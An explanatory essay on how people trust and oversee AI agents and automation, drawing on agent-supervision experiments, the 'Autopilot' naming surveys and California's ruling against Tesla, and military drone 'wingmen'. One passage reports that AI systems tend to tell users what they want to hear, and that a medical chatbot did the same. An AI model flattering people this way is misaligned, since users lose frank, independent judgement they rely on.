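*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) varied how much of the work people handed over. Its 248 participants used a language-model agent, a program that carries out tasks by operating other software, for six simulated errands such as paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, approve or correct each action, do both, or only watch.

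| Who controls the agent | Correct outcomes, all six tasks | Currency exchange | Setting an alarm | Trip to Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plans and acts alone | 54% | 0% | 95% | 6% |
| Person checks each action | 53% | 0% | 89% | 23% |
| Person edits the plan | 47% | 10% | 75% | 3% |
| Person does both | 56% | 13% | 82% | 22% |

The averages do not differ reliably, but they combine several effects that cancel out. In the currency exchange task, the agent's plan put two transactions into one step, so the agent carried out only one of them, and people could fix this only by editing the plan. In the trip task, the plan was sound but the agent tended to choose the wrong itinerary, so checking its actions helped. In the alarm task, the plan was already perfect, and editing made it worse. People supervising an agent need to know which stage is likely to go wrong, and participants mostly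 didn't know.

People also trusted flawed plans. Among those who could not edit the plans, between 79% and 97% trusted each of the three flawed ones. Being able to edit the plans did not make trust better calibrated, as people's trust matched the quality of the plan about half the time in every group. Involvement also made the work more demanding, especially for people who took part in both stages.

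He and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo, a weak model by 2026 standards, so these failure rates are a poor guide to how often current agents fail. The harm from editing may apply better to them, because a more capable agent leaves its supervisor fewer errors to correct but just as many chances to make a good plan worse.

### Letting the AI answer for the team

In the errands experiment, researchers decided how much control each person had. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) let people decide for themselves and recorded how they treated the same AIs in two roles. In their trivia tournaments, 23 experienced players formed nine teams, each with two AI teammates per game from a pool of 16.

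On one kind of question, any player, human or AI, could buzz in and answer alone. A wrong answer shut the whole team out of the question and could cost points, so teams could mute an AI for the rest of the game. On the other kind, the human players agreed on an answer, saw both AIs' suggestions, confidence and explanations, and then gave the team's final answer. A muted AI still made suggestions on these questions, so teams could stop an AI from answering for them and still take its advice.

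The teams reached 81.7% accuracy on the questions they discussed. The humans' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4% of the time. Always picking the better of the two AI suggestions would have given 77.6% accuracy.

Only 7.7% of the final answers differed from both AIs' suggestions. Much of this agreement came from the roughly half of cases in which players had no answer or little confidence. In those cases they adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time, and the adopted answer was right 73.4% of the time. The players rarely gave up a correct answer for a wrong one (1.7%) or failed to adopt a correct suggestion when they were wrong (3.9%). They were much more flexible than the radiologists, perhaps because trivia players usually know when they don't have the answer.

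Their judgement was worst when one AI repeated their own mistake. In those cases, they missed the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time. If the bank gives clerks two programs, a second opinion that happens to agree with the clerk may do more harm than no second opinion.

Muting was harder to get right than taking advice. One team silenced an AI after it announced, with 90% confidence, that a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat described Willy Wonka, when the answer was Christ. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them on. But 73% of the decisions to mute came too late, and another 18% came about ten questions too early in a game of twenty. These estimates depend on guesses about what a human would have answered if the AI had been silent, and the question writers deliberately targeted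 the weaknesses of both humans and AIs, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Still, the teams got immediate feedback on every answer, which a clerk overseeing automatic payments may not get for weeks.

### Help on request or help that arrives

An AI can also take the initiative without making the decision. Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, tested this with Rush Hour, a puzzle in which players slide vehicles out of the way to free a red car. The 66 participants started each puzzle with $3 and lost a cent per second and five cents for every move the AI made. One group pressed a button when they wanted help. Another set a timer beforehand, and the AI stepped in if they did nothing for that long. A control group had no help. The AI always followed the shortest solution, so the two groups with help differed only in how it was triggered.

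People used the AI about equally under both arrangements. In puzzles where they got help, it made about 24 moves for the button group and 21 for the timer group, and the two groups progressed about equally far. The timer group rated the AI as more helpful (5.0 against 4.1 out of 7), but the difference was not statistically significant. It became significant when Luo and colleagues adjusted for how often people had received help or how far they got. Either adjustment is hard to interpret, because the timer could have affected both. With 22 people in each group, the study could detect only large effects, so it could have missed a modest difference in reliance.

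Even so, the preference for the timer contradicts the idea that people always want to be the ones who ask for help. But participants had set the timer themselves, and unrequested help may be less welcome when someone else chooses the timing.

### The role or its name

All these experiments changed who did what but not what people called the AI, so their effects come from the division of work. In the trivia tournament, for example, the AIs were "teammates" throughout, but players silenced them in one role and consulted them in the other.

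The division of work can also lead people to treat an AI as a teammate without being told it is one. The doctors in Everett's trial all used a system with the same instructions, but those who consulted it second wrote to it more as they would to a colleague, thanking it or telling it "Yes, that is a great thought". This is probably partly because it had just commented on their reasoning, which invites a reply. The doctors who treated it most like a teammate did not get better results.

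Labels can affect reliance even when the AI's role stays the same. Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), in *Trust and reliance on AI*, found that merely knowing advice came from an AI led people to follow it too much, even if it contradicted other information and their own assessment. This overreliance often left them and third parties worse off. The result does not transfer directly to the "teammate" label, which concerns how people should regard an adviser rather than what kind of thing it is.

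Some people may not want an AI to be a teammate. Of the 22 people in the puzzle study's control group, 17 said they would want an AI to be a tool, and one wanted to avoid the "distraction of being a teammate". None of them had used the AI in the study, so their preferences were not based on working with it.

There is less evidence on how names affect actual behaviour. Chen's companion video barely changed agreement with Theta's answers. Managers checked ALEX-3's drafts less well only in organisations that already had AI agents on the organisation chart. The tasks were too different to compare the size of a label's effect with that of a change in order.

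The bank could use four groups of clerks to test whether the name matters on its own or mainly strengthens anchoring. Two groups would see the program's recommendation at once, and the other two would record their own decision first. In each pair, one group would know the program as a tool and the other as Sam. If the name matters on its own, clerks working with Sam should accept more wrong recommendations than clerks using the tool, whether or not they decide first. If it mainly strengthens anchoring, that gap should shrink when clerks decide first. The bank would need many clerks to detect the change.

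## Does team language hide what a system cannot do?

The bank's clerks can check a sample of the program's recommendations to see how often it is right. They will find it harder to learn what the program never does, such as noticing that the data it receives have changed. Critics of team language argue that it hides such gaps because people assume an AI called a teammate does what human teammates do.

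### What the critics fear

In 2007, researchers in human–robot interaction argued that robots would fail as teammates. They compared robots with the good team members described in research on human teams, and concluded that robots lack a sense of self and humanlike mental models (working ideas of how the task will go and how the other members will behave). They expected people to distrust such robots and reject them from the team.

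In *Hitting the Books*, an extract from his book *Human-Centered AI*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman grants that a perfect teammate sounds appealing. But he asks whether users will be "misled, deceived, and disappointed", because human partners are very different from computers. He prefers "tele-bot" for a device that a person controls, such as a Mars rover or a surgical robot.

Shneiderman also thinks the metaphor misdirects designers. In SF Magazine's *Robots Aren't Fellow Travelers*, he complains that it encourages them "to emulate human abilities" instead of using what computers do better, such as searching huge databases. A designer who thinks of Sam as a colleague might give clerks a chat window, while one who thinks of Sam as a tool might show them a customer's last 500 payments on one screen.

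The same article cites Lionel Robert, who worked on the meta-analysis of robots' apologies. He warns that people who treat humanlike robots as teammates may misuse them out of emotional attachment, expect them to take responsibility, and misjudge what they are for. In HR Reporter's *AI as 'teammate'?*, Mohammad Keyhani, a business professor at the University of Calgary, similarly argues that calling AI office software a teammate implies that nobody else is responsible for its work.

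Sarkar (2023) also prefers "tool", partly for a different reason. He argues that describing AI use as "collaboration" takes credit away from the people whose labour went into the system. This objection would apply even if every user understood the system perfectly.

The objection about hidden limits has three steps:

1. People who hear "teammate" expect what they would expect of a human colleague, including common sense, noticing trouble and asking for help.
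2. The machine does not do these things, or does them unreliably.
3. While the work goes well, nothing reveals the difference, so people discover it only when the machine fails.

A small calculation shows how this could happen at the bank. Suppose that something is wrong with the program's data on 5% of days, for example because a supplier has dropped the column showing the recipient's country. A human analyst would probably ask where the column went, but the program carries on making recommendations. What a clerk should conclude from its silence depends on how likely it is to speak up:

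chance of trouble, given silence = *p* × (1 − *w*) ÷ [*p* × (1 − *w*) + (1 − *p*)]

Here *p* is the chance of trouble on any day and *w* is the chance that the program would warn of it. A clerk who knows that the program never gives warnings sets *w* at 0, and the estimated chance of trouble on a day without a warning stays at 5%. A clerk who expects Sam to warn of trouble nine times in ten, as a good colleague might, sets *w* at 0.9 and gets about 0.5%. If Sam in fact never gives warnings, this clerk underestimates the danger about tenfold, and each quiet day seems reassuring until a missed fraud is discovered.

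### What the advocates reply

Advocates of team language intend it partly as advice to designers. Lyons and colleagues, and the US National Academies in their 2021 report on human–AI teaming, argue that it directs designers to communication, shared awareness and back-up, which the word "tool" leaves out. Someone designing a fraud tool may think only about the accuracy of its recommendations, while someone designing a member of the fraud team also has to ask how clerks will know what data it has and who takes over when it can't handle a case. If that designer makes the program warn of missing data nine times in ten, the clerk is right to be reassured when Sam gives no warning.

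Advocates of team language can also point out that calling a system a "tool" does not reveal its limits. Pilots regard flight-deck automation as equipment, but those in Klein and colleagues' icing example still learned of the problem late.

The two sides mostly agree that machines fall short of human teammates. Shneiderman notes that even Klein and colleagues offered their ten challenges partly as "cautionary tales". Critics want a word other than "teammate", while advocates want designers to close the gap. Designers have closed some of that gap since 2007, because a language model can explain itself and ask a question when a request is unclear.

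Nicholas Vincent, a computer scientist at Simon Fraser University, told HR Reporter that good mentors flag your bad ideas, while AI systems tend to tell you what you want to hear. The medical chatbot in Everett's trial behaved much the same way. A clerk who expects Sam to disagree frankly could mistake its agreement for an independent opinion.

Advocates can also dispute that the word "teammate" creates false expectations. Gonzalez and colleagues, for instance, define teaming without claiming that AI has humanlike agency. The labelling experiments partly support this view. Harris-Watson's students rated an AI "teammate" far below a human on the capacity to feel, and Hoffmann's readers still saw a tool. But those ratings concern the AI's mind and role, and someone who is sure that Sam feels nothing can still assume that it would mention a missing column.

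The advocates again point to design in response to the claim that people discover limits only through failure, because a system that signals its uncertainty shows its limits earlier. Carter and colleagues' model also predicts this, whatever the system is called.

Bruni and colleagues, who build such systems, call the choice between "tool" and "teammate" "quite sterile" because it ignores the characteristics of real systems. They propose the metaphor of a sidekick instead. The argument is easier to settle if one asks who hears the word "teammate". An engineer can draw on human teams for a checklist of warnings and handovers, and the branch manager can still introduce the finished product as a screening tool. The objection that team language hides a system's limits applies mainly to what the manager tells the clerks.

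### What drivers think "Autopilot" allows

Driver assistance is the best-tested case of a name that implies more than a system can do. Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0, where the person does everything, to Level 5, where the car can drive itself in all conditions. At Level 2, the car controls its speed and lane position, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Tesla sold its Level 2 system as Autopilot.

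In 2018, the American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) surveyed 2,005 drivers by telephone about Level 2 driving automation. Each driver heard two of five system names, picked at random, and was not told the brand or what the system did. *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (IIHS, 2019) reports that 48% of those asked about Autopilot thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for every other name. For taking a nap, the figures were 6% and 3%. Eric Teoh's journal article on the survey, *What's in a Name?*, adds that the percentage of drivers who thought a behaviour was safe was highest for Autopilot for every behaviour.

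About 800 people answered for each name, so a 15-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Because names were randomly assigned, the name caused the difference, though not necessarily through its meaning, since many drivers may have heard news stories about Autopilot. Tesla told Digital Trends that the survey did not represent the perceptions of Tesla owners.

A later survey did ask owners. In *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) questioned about 200 regular users each of Autopilot, General Motors' Super Cruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. According to IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, 42% of Autopilot users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. The table compares this with the earlier survey.

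| System | Thought hands-off driving safe, knowing only the name | Owners comfortable treating the car as self-driving | Warned drivers who took their hands off (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 48% | 42% | Yes |
| ProPILOT Assist | 33% | 12% | Yes |
| Super Cruise | 33% or less | 53% | No |

(The two percentage columns answer different questions, so the comparison that matters is between systems within each column.)

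People who judged the systems by name alone trusted Autopilot too much and Super Cruise too little. More of them thought it was safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot than with Super Cruise, although Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that allowed it, using a camera to make sure drivers watched the road.

The owners' answers also weaken Tesla's objection, because many regular Autopilot users misunderstood the system too. But Super Cruise users were even more comfortable treating their cars as self-driving, though the name suggests less autonomy. Hands-free driving may suggest autonomy more strongly than a name does. Owners also chose their cars, so the three groups may have differed before they bought them.

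### One car with two names

Singer and Jenness (2020) tested what drivers do, whereas surveys record what people say is safe. For *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, a study for the American charity the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, they recruited 90 drivers who had never used a Level 2 system. All of them used the same Cadillac, with its logos covered and Super Cruise installed. Half learned about the system as "AutonoDrive" from materials that emphasised its capabilities, and half as "DriveAssist" from materials that emphasised its limits. Both versions included all the important safety information. Each driver then travelled about 31 miles on a quiet motorway with a researcher in the passenger seat. Partway through, the system handed back control without advance warning.

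Nearly everyone in both groups understood they had to keep paying attention. But the AutonoDrive group was more likely to believe the car could detect and avoid vehicles beside it, although all the materials stated that it couldn't. These drivers kept their hands off the wheel and their feet away from the pedals for more of the trip. According to the fact sheet from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, they were also more likely to take five seconds or longer to respond when the system handed back control. A car going 60 miles an hour travels about 440 feet in five seconds.

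This is the best evidence that overselling a system changes behaviour as well as opinions. However, as with ALEX-3, the experiment compared two whole presentations, so it does not isolate the effect of the name. The AutonoDrive booklet showed a smiling driver with her hands behind her head, while the DriveAssist one showed a driver with her hands on her lap near the wheel. The narrator of the AutonoDrive video sounded more energetic, but read the limitations quickly in a flat voice.

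The drive did not correct the false beliefs. Singer and Jenness had predicted that the differences between the groups would shrink after the drive, but many persisted and some grew. According to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, 42% of the AutonoDrive group said after driving that the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% of the DriveAssist group. More than half of the AutonoDrive group still did not say this.

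Longer experience with a system can correct people's beliefs about it, though not always. Singer and Jenness describe a simulator study by Beggiato and Krems in which 51 people read an accurate, an overstated or an understated description of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. Over three drives in six weeks, their beliefs became more accurate, and those who had read the overstated description ended up trusting the system least. In a follow-up on real roads, 15 people drove the same route ten times and tended to forget limitations they had learned in training but never encountered on the road.

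This supports the critics' claim that people discover limits only through failure. People can also lose sight of limits they once knew if nothing goes wrong. A bank that warns its clerks on their first day that Sam can't recognise a forged invoice should not expect them to remember the warning a year later.

### California against Tesla

Singer and Jenness note that American crash investigators had identified overreliance on Autopilot as a factor in a fatal crash, and that one member of the investigating board feared drivers would infer from the name that they "need not pay any attention to the driving task". In November 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla under advertising law of misleading buyers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", the name of a more advanced system that also works on city streets. The DMV also objected to advertising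 that promised trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

A judge who hears such cases for the state proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars there for 30 days. In December 2025, the department adopted the judge's finding that both names were misleading and broke state law, but softened the penalty (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot" before the sales suspension took effect. Tesla had already renamed the other system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and Roy and Kirkham (2025) report in *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* that the department had therefore narrowed its focus to "Autopilot".

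On 17 February 2026, the department announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing and would keep its licences (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). But Tesla has not accepted the finding, and a few days earlier it had asked a Los Angeles court to overturn the order (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). No ruling had been reported by early December 2026, so the finding stands.

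Tesla argues that nobody could buy or use either system without seeing "clear and repeated statements" that it does not make the car autonomous. It adds that the department called no consumers as witnesses and relied almost entirely on a law professor, according to KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026). The AutonoDrive experiment supports both sides. As Tesla would predict, nearly all its drivers understood the central warning that they must pay attention. But a plain statement about vehicles at the side worked less well when the rest of the presentation suggested a more capable car.

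A separate lawsuit by Tesla buyers shows how hard it is to prove how a claim affected particular people. In October 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that thousands of Californian buyers could not sue jointly over Tesla's claims about self-driving because they could not show that all of them had seen the statement in question. The court did not decide whether the statement was false, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The buyers have since asked the full court to step in, Law360 reports.

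In 2026, Tesla began calling Full Self-Driving "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites but kept the name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States (Claims Journal, *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators*, 2026). Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, attributes the change to German complaints that the old name was misleading. Comparing European and American drivers would not isolate the effect of the name, because the version that Dutch regulators approved in April is also more restrictive than the American one.

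### From "Autopilot" to "teammate"

The driving studies give some support to critics of the word "teammate". They show that a name can change what people think they may safely do, and that a presentation can lead people to believe things it explicitly denies. Neither effect seems specific to cars.

But "Autopilot," the name that misled drivers, is not team language. It suggests a machine that does the job alone, and Lyons and colleagues contrasted the autopilot with a wingman. In the IIHS survey, fewer people thought it was safe to let go of the wheel when the system's name suggested a helper, such as BMW's Driving Assistant Plus or Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, and those names were the closest to team language. This fits Harris-Watson's suggestion that employers call an AI an "assistant" instead of a teammate. It also suggests that the problem with "Autopilot" is that it promises too much competence,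 which a name for a tool can do as easily as team language can.

The two words should also lead to different mistakes. A driver who takes "Autopilot" literally stops watching the road, while a clerk who takes "teammate" literally may keep working but expect Sam to say when something is wrong. Ratings of trust or agency might not reveal that expectation. Researchers could look for it by copying the IIHS survey, telling office workers only that a program is a "teammate", an "assistant" or a "tool", and asking, for example, whether it would be safe to release a payment without opening the file or to assume that the program would mention missing data.

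The effect of "teammate" will probably be smaller than that of "Autopilot", since the word doesn't specify which tasks the system can handle. Holterhoff, a software industry analyst, writes that "AI teammate" has dominated the marketing of workplace AI for years, so the word is now a sales term as much as a manager's choice. Its vagueness would also make it harder to challenge in court. The Californian department could call the name "Full Self-Driving" misleading because the car needs a driver. A clerk who complained that Sam had not behaved like a teammate would have no such standard to point to, and the supplier could answer that it only meant that they would work together.

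## Do pilots trust a drone differently when it is called a wingman?

"Wingman" sets a more specific expectation than "teammate" because it names a job that pilots have done themselves. A fighter pilot's wingman flies with the leader, follows the leader's plan, watches the parts of the sky that the leader can't, and helps if an enemy attacks. A pilot told that a drone is a wingman can compare it with the people who have flown in that position.

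Lieutenant Commander Mark Jbeily, who instructs US Navy strike-fighter pilots, told TWZ in 2025 for *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen* that pilots trust human wingmen because the wings on a pilot's chest show that the pilot has completed an established training programme and will behave in a predictable, standardised way. After a flight, the leader can also ask why the wingman did one thing and not another. Jbeily wants pilots to be able to trust drones in the same way. He thinks this will take some live flying as well as simulation, much as pilots fire a real missile on a test range before they have to fire one in combat.

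Calling someone a wingman doesn't imply a fixed amount of trust, even among humans. In a survey published in 2018, 74 operational F-16 pilots, with an average of 1,700 flying hours, rated how far they would trust three kinds of human wingman. They trusted an unfamiliar, inexperienced wingman least, an unfamiliar but experienced one more, and a familiar, experienced one most. Each difference was well beyond chance. Experience and familiarity each seem to increase trust, since only one of them changed at each step.

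A new drone is unfamiliar and has a short record. If pilots took the word "wingman" literally, they might treat the drone like a newcomer to the squadron, and the label would add little to their trust. The survey's own lesson was that, in testing, pilots who compare a new drone with a colleague they have flown with for years will favour the colleague, partly for reasons unrelated to the drone's abilities.

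A good wingman also notices when the leader is struggling. The survey asked the same pilots how comfortable they would be with an aircraft system that monitored their heart rate, brain activity, mental alertness or performance, or that changed its behaviour in response. They were moderately comfortable with all seven versions, though pilots who believed that any error means a machine is broken rated some of them lower. The descriptions didn't mention what sensors they would have to wear or whether the data could be used to stop them flying, and either detail might have made them much less comfortable.

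### What the drones do now

The US Air Force calls its new uncrewed jets collaborative combat aircraft, or CCAs. It has ordered the FQ-42 Vengeance from General Atomics and the FQ-44 Fury from Anduril into production. *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the Air Force expects CCAs to start entering service around the end of the decade and wants at least 500 by 2032. Pilots of the F-22 fighter will be the first to control them from the air.

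Those pilots began with an older drone, the MQ-20 Avenger. In October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to command one over Nevada, a first for the programme, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20* describes a later demonstration in which an F-22 sent the MQ-20 orders to manoeuvre, change its route, patrol and engage airborne threats.

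In the summer of 2026, crewed fighters flew alongside both new designs but did not control them. Then, in early October, an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A, the prototype of the Fury. D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, quotes the Air Force's description of the pilot as an airborne "quarterback" who gave high-level tactical orders to a single drone. The drone's software carried them out in a series of manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

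On 26 October, several CCAs flew in formation under the control of Shield AI's Hivemind software (Comoglio, 2026, *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*). They also practised tactics for fighting enemy aircraft too far away to see (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). By 1 December, a YFQ-42A had fired a missile from its internal weapons bay at a digital target (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*).

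A human operator alone decides whether the drones release a weapon, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, an announcement of an earlier missile test. In the same announcement, General Dale White said that the aircraft can go through the steps of firing "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

### Wingman, quarterback or tool

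Pilots hear several descriptions of this arrangement. "Loyal wingman" was a common name for such drones before "collaborative combat aircraft" replaced it in official use, and journalists still use it. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) uses both "loyal wingmen" and "quarterback" for the October flight. "Quarterback" describes the pilot. In American football, the quarterback directs the other players in the attack, so the word makes clear who gives the orders without making the drone sound loyal or brave.

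The three words suggest different responses from a drone when something unexpected happens. The table lists what a pilot might infer from each word's ordinary meaning. No study has measured these expectations in pilots who heard the different words.

| Situation | If the drone is a "wingman" | If the pilot is a "quarterback" | If the drone is a "tool" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone detects a threat that the pilot has missed | It warns the pilot and helps | It carries on with the play unless told otherwise | It shows the threat if someone designed it to |
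| The pilot gives an unwise order | It questions the order | It carries out the order | It carries out the order |
| The radio link fails | It uses its judgement and the shared plan | It finishes the play | It follows a preset rule |

"Quarterback" fits the October flight best, since the pilot gave broad orders and the software carried them out. "Tool" makes the drone sound simpler than it is, because a pilot doesn't steer it turn by turn. "Wingman" fits the formation flying and the services' ambitions, but it could lead a pilot to expect unprompted help. A human wingman who sees an enemy closing on the leader may be able to shoot if the mission's rules allow it, but a CCA has to wait for a person to decide. This is a military example of the critics' worry that team language hides a machine's limits.

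The word "wingman" also fits badly with some plans for using drones. According to TWZ, the Navy has put forward a concept for cheap, "consumable" drones that would have short service lives and end up as one-way attack weapons or training targets. No leader would use a human wingman that way. A pilot who thought of a drone as a comrade might hesitate to sacrifice it, even if losing it was part of the plan. That would be a different mistake from trusting the drone too much, and trust ratings might not reveal it.

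### One faulty drone among four

A pilot with several drones also has to decide whether a mistake by one is a reason to doubt the others. In what psychologists call the pull-down effect, one unreliable part of a system lowers people's trust in all of it. Most of the evidence for the effect came from laboratory tasks, so Joseph Lyons, who also led the 2021 paper on human–autonomy teaming, and his colleagues tested it with fighter pilots.

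*Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes the experiment, in which thirteen experienced pilots, some of them retired, flew six missions in a realistic cockpit simulator. In each mission, they watched four CCAs for errors, reported odd behaviour and chose one drone to strike a ground target. One drone was unreliable in four of the missions, and all the drones worked perfectly in the other two.

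Each pilot therefore judged 24 drones: four faulty ones, 12 good ones that flew with a faulty one, and eight good ones that flew only with other good ones. A pull-down effect would have made pilots trust the 12 less than the eight, but the researchers found no significant difference. Pilots reported a higher workload with the unreliable drones, and a lower workload when they trusted the drones more.

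Lyons told Dolan that the sample was small and that other researchers should repeat the study. With 13 people, an experiment of this kind can reliably detect only a large effect, of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a modest pull-down effect. The results do show that one bad drone did not ruin these pilots' trust in the rest.

Judging each drone on its own record, as a leader would judge human wingmen, seems fair but can miss faults in software the drones share. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a third of faults come from the shared software and the rest from a single aircraft's sensors or engine. When one drone misidentifies a target, there is then a one-in-three chance that the others would make the same mistake. Pilots might overlook this risk if they think of the drones as four separate wingmen, and see it sooner if they think of them as four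 copies of one tool. Trusting the other drones somewhat less after one fails would then be good calibration, as long as the drop in trust was in proportion to the risk.

### Good and bad advice from the drones

Lyons's pilots looked for errors in the drones' behaviour, whereas in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) the errors were in the information the drones supplied. Scielzo and Lin work for CAE USA, a military training company that also paid for the study. They put 28 people, half of them military pilots and half with almost no flying experience, in an F-16 simulator with a tablet that controlled four CCAs. In each mission, participants searched for enemy air-defence sites and tried to tell real targets from decoys.

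The tablet combined the drones' sensor readings into a score for each of five possible targets. A score above 80% meant that the participant should attack. The scores were right in some missions and misleading in others, but participants could check the individual drones' readings. After each decision they learned whether they had been right. Throughout, they rated their trust from 1 to 5 on the tablet.

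Trust averaged 3.82 in missions where the advice was good, or good at the start, and 2.37 where it was bad, or bad at the start, a gap of about 1.8 standard deviations. In the live experiment with 778 people, the smallest effect of the word "teammate" that would have been statistically significant was about a seventh of a standard deviation. The tasks and scales differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a drone's performance can change trust far more than a label is likely to.

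Scielzo and Lin also concluded that early impressions lasted. Trust did not differ reliably between missions with five good recommendations and missions with three good recommendations followed by two bad ones. This finding is less secure. The paper's table and text differ on the order of good and bad advice in two of the four missions, although the text fits the results better. The analysis included fewer than 90 of the 112 possible missions and seems to treat several missions by the same person as independent.

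If early impressions last, the first few flights with a new drone matter a great deal, and what the squadron hears about it beforehand might too. But participants also seemed to start afresh with each mission, so a bad first day may not damage trust permanently.

Participants who reported more trust in a questionnaire after a mission had also followed more of the recommendations during that mission (a correlation of .48). As in the Caskade experiments, good advice could explain both the higher trust and the greater compliance. The ratings on the tablet were not significantly related to performance.

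The pilots had a stronger general tendency to trust technology than the novices (3.96 vs. 3.58 out of 5), and they made more positive comments about the drones. They were 50 years old on average, 17 years older than the novices, so age or experience could explain the difference. Scielzo and Lin's introduction describes a shift from "tools to teammates", but all participants used the same system and were given the same description of it.

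### How many wingmen can one pilot watch?

On 1 December 2026, at a military simulation conference, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey of the Air Force's acquisition office warned about how much information pilots will have to handle. He said a "massive cognitive load" was already overwhelming operators in general. With CCAs, he said, the Air Force would risk "drowning people in the data" once it had connected everything, if it wasn't careful. Trevithick reports that the Air Force has not made clear how many drones each pilot will manage, but past suggestions range from three to eight.

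Cropsey's model for a good design was a phone, which is complex inside but simple to use. That is an argument for a better tool. A drone wingman might also spare the pilot the complexity, because a leader doesn't have to read a human wingman's instruments. This works only if the drone can safely be left alone, so the pilot still has to decide whether to trust it.

A simple calculation shows the connection. If a pilot checks each drone in turn, then:

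drones one pilot can manage = time between checks on the same drone ÷ time each check takes

Suppose a check takes ten seconds. A pilot who is willing to check each drone only every 40 seconds can manage four. A pilot who distrusts them and checks each one every 20 seconds can manage two, and one who has to manage eight can check each one only every 80 seconds. If flying the fighter takes half of the pilot's time, the pilot can manage half as many drones at each of these intervals. Earlier research on drone operators put the limit at about four drones under active control.

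A pilot with eight drones will rely on them heavily whether or not they seem trustworthy, because there is no time to do anything else. Ranes and colleagues also observed Army aviators and found that workload predicted their use of automation better than trust ratings did. If a busy pilot leaves the drones alone, an observer therefore can't tell whether the word "wingman" increased the pilot's trust.

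Distance adds to the problem. Jbeily pointed out that the drones might be dozens or hundreds of miles away, so pilots may never see them during a mission. A leader can often judge a human wingman by looking out of the cockpit, but can judge a distant drone only from the display.

### Trusting the software that flies the pilot's own aircraft

*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) examines pilots' trust in autonomous software that flies the aircraft they are sitting in during a dogfight. Nine pilots each took part in nine live-flight scenarios. They managed the wider mission while monitoring the software, and could disengage it.

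To measure trust without interrupting pilots for ratings, the researchers recorded how often pilots took control away from the software, how much they looked back to check on it, and how hard they were working. They checked these measures against ordinary trust questionnaires and concluded that they could indicate trust in real time. A pilot who trusts the software can look away from it for longer to do other work.

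Looking away is an imperfect sign of trust, because a pilot may stop checking the software when another task becomes urgent, or stare at its display because it is interesting. Highland and colleagues also note that researchers still have to determine whether the trust they measured is appropriate, too high or too low. For example, knowing that a pilot looked at the software a fifth of the time doesn't show whether that was enough.

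One rule for sorting trust appears in Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, a presentation on dogfighting software, which takes it from research by Okamura and Yamada. It compares the pilot's estimate of how often the software would succeed with the true rate and with how often the pilot would succeed alone:

overtrust: pilot's estimate of the software > pilot's own success rate > software's true success rate

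undertrust: pilot's estimate of the software < pilot's own success rate < software's true success rate

Suppose a pilot would win 60% of fights in some situation and the software would win 50%. A pilot who thinks the software would win 55% overestimates it but still has good reason to take control, so under this rule the pilot isn't overtrusting. The mistake becomes dangerous only when the estimate passes 60%.

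Imagine a large group of pilots whose estimates average 55%, with a standard deviation of ten points. About 31% of them would estimate more than 60% and wrongly leave the software in control. If calling the drone a wingman raised every estimate by 1.4 points, a seventh of a standard deviation, that share would rise to about 36%. Most pilots would make the same choice either way, but five more in every hundred would make the wrong one. If the software were better than the pilots, the same shift would lead more of them to the right choice.

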